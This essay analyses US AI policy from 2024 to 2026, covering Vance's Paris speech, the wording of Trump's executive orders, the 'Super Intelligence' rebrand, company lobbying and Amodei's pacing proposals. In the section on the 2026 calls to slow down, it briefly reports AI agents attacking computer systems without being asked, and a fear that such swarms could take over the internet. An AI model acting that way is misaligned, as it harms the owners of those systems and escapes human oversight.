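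The hearing took place six days after Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, and Vance had worked in venture capital himself. But he had not simply adopted the investors' program, and his distrust of big companies seems to have been real. Startup investors disliked Lina Khan's record on mergers as chair of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, but GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* (2024) noted that Vance thought she was "doing a pretty good job" of suing large technology companies.

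In July 2024 Vance also told the committee that AI chatbots could help predators reach children, and called the worry "legitimate". In Paris he mentioned child predators only to say that stopping them was different from policing misinformation.

California's SB 1047 is a good test of his claim. If incumbents wanted safety rules to keep competitors out, they should have supported the bill. Instead, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI fought it. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that opponents stressed compliance costs for startups, so some of the world's largest companies were using the burden on small ones to defeat a rule aimed mainly at themselves. Musk, who owns an OpenAI competitor, called supporting the bill a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic pushed for amendments that eased developers' legal obligations,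 but then stopped short of endorsing the bill. After OpenAI opposed the bill, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged people to retract their earlier claims that it would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly.

Vance's claim fits something OpenAI had asked for. According to *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 that an American or global agency license powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away" from developers who broke safety standards. Licensing is a well-known way to protect incumbents, because a newcomer has to satisfy the regulator before it can start competing. OpenAI already had the world's best-known chatbot and could afford the lawyers it would need to get a license.

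By the time of the Paris summit, Altman was no longer making that case. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that when Sky News asked Altman about regulation there, he said Europeans "don't have to regulate more". So Vance was warning the audience about companies that wanted strict rules while the head of the most famous AI company was in Paris arguing against them.

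The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called Vance's claim a known falsehood, arguing that the biggest companies had opposed every relevant regulation in public and in private. That is too strong, given the licensing proposal, but by February 2025 thezvi was closer to the truth than Vance, whose claim was about two years out of date. Anthropic's later support for California's SB 53 was a better example of what Vance described, though that law mostly spares small companies.

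Vance told governments to ask whether a safety rule that an incumbent wants would benefit "our people" or the incumbent. That is a sensible question, and it also applies when an incumbent wants a rule dropped. It helps to look at how a rule works before asking who supports it. A license that every developer needs favors companies that already have one, while a rule that starts at $100 million in training costs falls on the leaders and spares most newcomers. A rule can also benefit both a company and the public. For example, strict inspections may help an airline with a good safety record as well as its passengers.

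### The line that reporters quoted

About seven minutes into the speech, Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. Almost eight minutes later, as he was closing, he added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Many people read only the first remark. The Associated Press's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) quoted it up to the word "building", omitting his mention of power plants and his later qualification. *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I.* (2025) ended the quotation at "safety". A technology news story, *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, described him as attacking AI safety "in all its guises". Thezvi quoted the sentence just before the qualification, left out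 the qualification, and concluded that Vance opposed trying to ensure that humans survive.

With the qualification, Vance was ranking safety below opportunity rather than rejecting it altogether. The difference matters to a foreign official deciding whether to propose, for example, joint testing of models for cyberattack capabilities. A government that ranks safety second might agree to an inexpensive, low-profile project, but it would be pointless to propose one to a government that rejects safety work entirely.

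Still, the qualification committed Vance to little, since he did not say which concerns he would keep or who would deal with them. The best clue is a story he told just before it, about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Vance said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and then compared them to AI. On this view, the danger depends on who holds the technology. That covers hostile governments and criminals. But a sword cannot act on its own, so the comparison leaves out AI that nobody controls, which is what the researchers most worried about catastrophic risk fear. Vance had not offered a safety policy, but the reporters who dropped the qualification still misstated his position.

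### Europe, authoritarian suppliers and jobs

Vance also attacked two European Union laws. He said that the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to police illegal content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, imposed heavy legal costs on small firms and led some to block European users. He added that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

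Neither law is about AI safety. The European Union's law on AI safety, the AI Act, had taken effect in August 2024, but Vance did not mention it by name. Like Cruz in his letter about foreign influence, he used complaints about speech rules to argue against regulating AI. He had also linked European technology rules to defense in the past. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, noted that he had once suggested the United States might rethink its NATO commitments if Europe cracked down on Musk's X.

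He then warned the audience about cheap technology from authoritarian countries, citing security cameras and 5G phone equipment. He said that depending on such suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but DeepSeek's free app was in the news, and he reminded his listeners that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". So he accepted that AI could be dangerous enough to justify government restrictions on adversaries.

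Finally, Vance disputed the idea that AI will take people's jobs. He said that it "will never replace human beings", and that too many AI industry leaders missed the point when they talked about replacing workers. He argued that most immediate uses of AI, in fields from law to manufacturing, supplement what people do. That reasonably described most AI products in early 2025, but it doesn't justify saying "never". Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, told the same summit that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. Vance offered training to workers who would use AI but had no plan for people who lost their jobs to it.

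### How people received the speech

American supporters of light regulation were delighted. David Sacks called the speech brilliant. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, welcomed it as a rejection of Europe's "precautionary" approach, which restricts a technology until its makers can show that it is safe. It also praised Vance for remaining open to Europeans who wanted to change course. Hodges (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, wrote in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that no administration had ever had a more coherent technology policy. Hodges quoted the qualification about safety but still read the speech as telling Europe to replace its "regressive overemphasis on AI safety".

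European leaders responded more mildly than might have been expected. Von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left the hall, said that AI "needs the confidence of the people" and has to be safe. But she also promised to cut red tape, and Macron had called for simpler European rules the day before. Both were courting investors, so they were already partly open to Vance's argument on regulation. Von der Leyen answered him more directly when they met later that day, a few hours after she had promised a response to Trump's new steel tariffs. Vance had asked Europeans to look at AI with optimism, and she said they should view relations between Europe and the United States the same way.

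Many safety researchers were dismayed, though they blamed the summit as much as Vance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, and Amodei also called it a missed opportunity. Others at the summit had also given safety less weight than opportunity. The day before Vance spoke, Pichai had said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), and OpenAI executives found that government leaders cared more about attracting data centers than about safety.

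Some critics of the technology industry welcomed the turn away from AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that speculation about human extinction had always distracted people from the harm that AI was already doing. But the only such harms Vance discussed were biased image generators and foreign surveillance.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worries about catastrophic risk, took a calmer view. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he thought Vance was right about a lot and expected opinion on AI to be quite different again by 2026. Opinion did change, and in June 2026 Trump signed his order on government access to new models before their release.

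### What the speech told allies

In January, Trump had ordered American officials to review Biden's policies. Vance was speaking to governments that had signed the 2023 agreement alongside the United States and had expected to build on it. He told them that working together on safety was no longer an American priority. Instead, he invited allies to cooperate by helping to keep AI and advanced chips from adversaries, buying American technology, and regulating American companies lightly.

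American diplomats reportedly sent the same message in private. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted that the summit's closing statement not mention existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The United States still did not sign the statement.

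Some joint work on safety continued after the speech. In July 2026, American and British government testers together assessed the hacking ability of China's Kimi K3. The American testers' organization had by then dropped "safety" from its name.

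## The wording of federal AI documents, 2019 to 2026

Trump first put the word "dominance" into an executive order on AI 19 days before Vance's Paris speech. Trump had also signed AI orders in his first term, so his earlier and later wording can be compared without bringing in Biden's.

The table covers two orders from Trump's first term and three from his second. It gives the number of times each word appears, including in the title, with the rate per thousand words in brackets. The lengths are approximate, and "cybersecurity" does not count as "security".

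| Trump's order | Words | Safe, safety | Trustworthy | Secure, security | Dominance | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13859, February 2019 | 2,700 | 4 (1.5) | 1 (0.4) | 14 (5.2) | 0 | 6 (2.2) |
| 13960, December 2020 | 2,550 | 4 (1.6) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (4.7) | 0 | 1 (0.4) |
| 14179, January 2025 | 650 | 1 (1.5) | 1 (1.5) | 4 (6.2) | 1 (1.5) | 3 (4.6) |
| 14365, December 2025 | 1,350 | 1 (0.7) | 0 | 1 (0.7) | 2 (1.5) | 3 (2.2) |
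| 14409, June 2026 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 15 (13.6) | 1 (0.9) | 0 |

The word "dominance" appears in neither of the first-term orders and four times in the three later ones, three of those in the phrase "global AI dominance". In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), has a section headed "Strengthening America's AI Dominance", with the same three purposes as the January order: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. White House staff can paste a stock phrase like this into almost any document, so its frequency is weak evidence of what they were thinking about.

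Trump continued to use "leadership" alongside "dominance". Relative to the length of the order, he used "leadership" more often in January 2025 than in any of the others. In the December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". This made leadership a means to dominance, whereas in January he had used the two words almost interchangeably.

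### Safe and trustworthy

Adjusted for length, "safe" is as common in the January 2025 order as in the 2019 one, and "trustworthy" is more common than in any of the others. But in the Federal Register text, both words come from the title of Biden's order, which Trump had to name to have officials review what agencies had done under it. The December 2025 order uses "safety" only in "child safety protections", one of the kinds of state law that Trump did not want Congress to override.

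Trump did not ask for AI to be safe in any of these three orders. He came closest in June 2026, when he wrote of deploying "the best and most secure technology". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has "best and safest tech" instead, so his staff were probably not strictly forbidden to use the word "safe".

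Safety was a minor subject in Trump's first-term orders too. The 2019 order, as published in the Federal Register, uses the word "safety" four times. Three of those uses concern federal data and models, which Trump wanted agencies to share with AI researchers while protecting safety, security and privacy. None of them concerns catastrophic risk.

Trump's executive orders used the word "trustworthy" before Biden's did. In 2019 Trump told NIST to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". In December 2020 he put the word in the title of an order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. The order set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI outside defense and intelligence, according to the Federal Register. Agencies had to keep their AI "safe, secure, and resilient", test it regularly and make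 its results understandable to its users. They also had to list their uses of AI and fix or retire any that broke the principles.

The word "trustworthy" appears only in the title of that order, but "trust" appears five times in the text. Trump wrote that the adoption of AI would "depend significantly on public trust". *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House page from his first term, presented fostering that trust as one of the order's purposes. Biden made a similar argument in 2024, that testing would help American AI to spread.

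Trump began both of his first-term AI orders by saying that AI "promises to drive" economic growth. Biden also mentioned promise at the start of his 2023 order, but he added a warning, saying that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril".

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a page on the government's AI website, lists the 2020 order among Trump's executive orders, below a statement that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". The current administration apparently still accepts the word "trustworthy" in the title of an older order, but Trump did not make trustworthiness a goal in any of the three later orders.

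### What the counts can prove

The rate of "security" in June 2026 was about 2.6 times its rate in 2019, but much of the increase comes from names. Of the 15 uses in the June order, as published in the Federal Register, eight are in the names of agencies, officials and legally defined computer systems, such as the National Security Agency. Without names, the rate rose from 4.4 per thousand words in 2019 to 6.4 in June 2026. The subject also matters, because an order about defending computer networks will naturally use the word more than one about state laws.

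The totals are even less reliable for the January 2025 order. Of its four uses of "secure" or "security", one is in the title of Biden's order, one is in the title of the national security adviser, and one is a verb, in the phrase "secure a brighter future". Only the remaining use refers to security as a goal. The order is also so short that a single word changes the rate by 1.5 per thousand, about four times as much as in the 2019 order.

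Word counts are most reliable for showing when a word first appeared or that it is absent. They clearly show that "dominance" entered Trump's AI orders in his second term and that "safety" is missing from the June 2026 order. But they miss synonyms. In December 2025 Trump also described a race with adversaries "for supremacy", and in June 2026 he did not use the word "leadership" but began by saying that the United States "continues to lead the world".

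Word counts also cannot show what a government does. Klare saw the June order and a national security memorandum from the same week as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance", even though the order does not contain the word "safety". Pérez-Urbina scored technology executives' writing for faith in technology and used the scores to choose passages for closer reading. He did not treat them as objective measures of what the executives believed, and he avoided claims about how their words affected society. The counts here can likewise only suggest which passages to read closely.

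### The policy sentence

The wording of an executive order matters most in the section that states national policy, because officials have to apply that section. In January 2025, Trump included human flourishing among the purposes of AI dominance in his policy sentence. That December, he removed all the purposes and wrote instead that dominance would be achieved "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI".

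This revision made it easier to justify targeting a state AI law. Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were inconsistent with the December policy. Its lawyers could choose a law because it was burdensome, without having to explain how it reduced American dominance, as the January wording would have required. They would still need legal grounds to defeat the law in court.

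The title of the December order is milder than its contents. The order's web address on the White House site still contains the words "eliminating state law obstruction", which appear to come from an earlier title.

In June 2026 Trump removed "dominance" from the sentence stating his AI policy, which was now "to promote AI innovation and security" by working with private companies. He still mentioned dominance in the paragraph before it, saying that better cybersecurity would enhance both dominance and national security. The table shows this change only as a fall from two uses to one. Dominance remained national policy, however, because Trump did not revoke the earlier orders.

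### Removing words from agency documents

Trump could revoke Biden's order immediately, but the language agencies had written under it was spread across rules, guidance and contracts. In January 2025 he therefore told officials to offer "all available exemptions" where they could not change a document right away. A Biden-era requirement could remain in a document even though companies and agencies no longer had to follow it.

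In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent a new research agreement to members of its AI Safety Institute's consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. The previous agreement had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members could contribute. The new one left out all three and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped references to labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from.

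The agreement covered only members' work with NIST, so a university could still study safety on its own. But a researcher deciding which project to propose could easily see what NIST now wanted. The AI Safety Institute kept its name for the next three months while working under an agreement that no longer listed safety as a relevant skill.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also removed the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was a poor description of the institute, which tested models only with their developers' agreement and had no power to regulate anyone. Lutnick still gave national security as a reason for the center to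 exist, saying it would make sure commercial AI met the government's security standards. The center continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

The July 2025 action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. This instruction was narrower than the March changes. It targeted language about false output and everyday harm, and did not call for changing the framework's statement that trustworthy AI should be safe and secure.

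Since the guide is voluntary, deleting a topic from it does not change anyone's legal duties. A bank whose software rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not the guide mentions diversity. But a bank that uses the guide as a checklist may be less likely to look for such discrimination once the topic is deleted.

### Super Intelligence

Trump made his largest change of vocabulary on September 29, 2026, in Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants.

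*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump tried out the name at the United Nations the week before the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. In the order, he justified the change by saying that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity".

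The order defines "Super Intelligence" using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Trump had used the same definition for "artificial intelligence" in January 2025, so the two terms cover the same systems. Super Intelligence therefore includes, for example, a program that predicts how many patients a veterans' hospital will admit next week. AI companies and researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect well beyond any human's, which does not yet exist.

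The order is therefore an unusually clear example of a change in wording without a change in law. Dickey, an attorney, called the immediate change "linguistic" in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis published the next day. The order gave companies no new duties and took no powers from agencies. Trump did ask for a legal change, giving Michael Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. But only Congress can put such a definition into law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in early December that Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

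The order can still cause practical trouble. Dickey pointed out that organizations may now see "SI" in federal documents while their contracts, internal policies and state laws use "AI". The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A company that sells software to both the federal and California governments will have to use both terms.

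Federal agencies also used both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". In the Newsweek article of December 6, Giella reported that officials had mostly complied, but found inconsistencies at some major departments. A State Department page described Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed had "AI" in their names.

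*MIT Technology Review* had found a similar mix a month earlier, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). Immigration officials were asking companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centers, and the National Institutes of Health had put up banners warning visitors that they might see either term. But the Pentagon used the old term when it announced a project the day after the order, and recent press releases from the health department did not use the new one. Hegseth himself said "AI" in an interview on October 3.

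Most of the continued use of "artificial intelligence" looks like habit and slow editing, since some departments used both terms in the same documents. Trump nevertheless treated the choice of term as a matter of loyalty. He called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on October 27 criticized The Wall Street Journal for not adopting his term.

The new vocabulary also makes it harder to discuss the systems that worry safety researchers most. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," while researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond any human's. The Federal Trade Commission has already used the one-word spelling in a press release. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the definition in Trump's order, that ban would also cover hospital forecasts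 and spam filters.

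## How AI companies argue from competition with China

The heads of AI companies changed their language too, and Sam Altman's Senate testimony is the clearest example. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman what rules he would write. Altman first suggested "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He hoped the rules would spare small companies and open-source developers.

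On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how much it would hurt America's chances if the government adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said he could not see how a company would comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for a single, light federal framework.

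Cruz's question invited that answer, and Altman could say that he was rejecting only a heavy-handed version of his own licensing idea. But a license is a form of prior approval, and he did not suggest a lighter form of approval.

Altman had begun to change his argument before Trump's election and DeepSeek's success. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He kept some of his earlier ideas, such as an international body for AI like the one that monitors nuclear energy. OpenAI's market position had also changed. In 2023 it was well ahead and stood to gain from licensing requirements, but by 2025 it had several close rivals, including one in China that was giving its models away.

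### What four companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI action plan and received 10,068 comments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic replied in March.

| Company | Main requests | How competition came into the argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, with voluntary federal testing; freedom to train on copyrighted work; faster construction of data centers and power plants; export rules that spread American AI among allies | DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was small and shrinking |
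| Google | One federal framework for frontier models in place of state laws; copyright exceptions for training; more energy; export rules that burdened American cloud companies less | America could lose its lead, and policymakers had paid too much attention to risk |
| Meta | A clear statement that training on public data is legal; no restrictions on open-weight models | If America held back its open models, the world would build on Chinese ones |
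| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government tests of American and foreign models for security risks; 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Very powerful AI might arrive by early 2027, and China should not have the chips to build it |

The companies' requests for energy had the strongest evidence. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only 51. Data centers need electricity, so a shortage would slow American companies whatever else the government did.

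The argument about copyright was weaker. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans lost "fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, "the race for AI is effectively over". Authors and publishers were already suing all four companies over training data, so the companies had a reason unrelated to China to want this protection. They could also pay copyright owners. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over about 500,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,000 a book. These companies were raising tens of billions of dollars, and the payment did not stop Anthropic from training models.

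President Trump nevertheless adopted the argument. In July 2025 he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learned from, and that China was not doing so. The action plan he released the same day did not mention copyright.

To show the burden of state laws, OpenAI cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. But most bills never become law, and many of these had little to do with frontier models. OpenAI did not estimate the cost of complying with the laws states had passed, which would have been a better measure.

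These four submissions are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the comments, many of which came from individuals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, built a searchable database of the comments' recommendations. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians signed one letter opposing the copyright exceptions. They also appealed to American leadership, saying it should not come at the expense of the country's creative industries.

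### One premise, different interests

The companies all started from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but the policies they drew from it depended on what they thought threatened that lead. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly pointed to rules on developers, while Anthropic pointed to Chinese access to chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said the danger was that Chinese companies would stop buying American ones and build their own, so it wanted freedom to sell.

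The second premise of each argument suited the company making it. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted fewer legal obligations, and Nvidia wanted customers. Tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic, which does not sell chips. These interests do not make the premises false, but an official told only that a policy would "beat China" had almost no basis for judging whether it would.

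Anthropic's submission matches its commercial interests least closely. The company did not ask for relief from state laws or for a copyright exception, though it would have gained from both. It may have expected its rivals to win both for the whole industry. But it also asked the government to keep testing models, including its own, when the White House was moving away from such testing.

### Money in the 2026 elections

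In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it started with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic, a major backer, gave it $20 million in February 2026.

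The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have safety plans. Leading the Future said that bills like his would slow American progress and give China a chance to win. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat would probably still go to a supporter of safety rules.

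After the primaries, the networks became more careful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The Intercept*, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

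By Stan's figures, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million, more than twice what the AI super PACs spent. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

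### The 2026 calls to slow down

By then the government was already doing some of what Altman had warned against. In June 2026 the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Companies that had opposed a licensing system now faced something similar without written rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes a software trade group official who wanted a "formal process" instead of one-off decisions.

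On September 12, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

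He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed and called the risks overblown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump refused, using the companies' own argument from the year before. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and he wanted to keep it that way. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

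### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei went further on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a federal law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes them:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, even if they never release it.
- The government, or testers it licensed, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and could block a release or a training run.
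- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would hold back models that passed certain levels of ability until their safeguards caught up.

Parekh points out that the powers to block training that Amodei proposed come close to a license to train. Altman had proposed licensing in 2023 but later dropped the idea. Amodei also wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, while the administration wanted to override state laws.

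Amodei still argued from competition with China. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it worked with China on safety, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. In September he had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while letting the United States keep its lead.

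That claim depends on how long the lead is. Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability. Suppose American companies could reach that point in January 2028 but delayed until January 2029. A Chinese company that stayed eight months behind the original American schedule would get there in September 2028, four months before the Americans.

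The plan can still work if Chinese developers slow down too, either under an agreement or because they have fewer chips and fewer American models to copy. Export controls could therefore matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China could stay one or two years behind with smuggled chips and stolen technology, but four or five years behind without them. Amodei's two positions are thus more compatible than they first appear, since the controls are meant to create the time he wants to spend on safety.

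Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought this was not enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States was serious.

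Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not stop alone, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei's own warning about swarms of agents makes that question harder to dismiss.

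### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that risk assessments and embedded evaluators "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models. He said these measures would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use.

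Sacks is right about fixed costs, as Andreessen and Horowitz were when they made the same point in 2024. But Amodei wrote his rules for frontier models, and a custom model that sorts an insurer's claims is not one. Sacks's objection would apply if Congress defined "frontier model" so loosely that it covered every modified version of one. It also applies to a new company that wants to build its own frontier model, since Amodei's plan, like licensing, would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

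Sacks had made a different argument on September 13. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can delay its own model without permission, but the companies may need it for the part of the plan that involves rivals slowing down together, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Amodei had said that some forms of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons.

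Sacks also suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down because they could be sued if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. That may well have been one motive, but it does not explain Amodei's November plan very well. A company worried mainly about liability would have asked for protection from lawsuits, and Amodei said that following the new rules should not provide it.

### Which positions cost something

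A company may be sincere when it asks for a rule it would profit from, but the request is not evidence of sincerity. Most of the March 2025 submissions are therefore weak evidence of what the companies believed, because OpenAI, Google and Meta gave up nothing by asking for fewer rules and cheaper data.

A company can also give up little by calling for everyone to slow down, especially if it is the leader. If all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that in September Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The steps a company takes alone are better evidence of its intentions.

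Anthropic has given up revenue and time for some of its positions. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also lost its Pentagon business by insisting on two limits. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better prevent misuse. Six weeks is a real sacrifice because, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, including several of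 its most senior developers.

Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day he announced the delay, which suggests that investors were not very worried about it.

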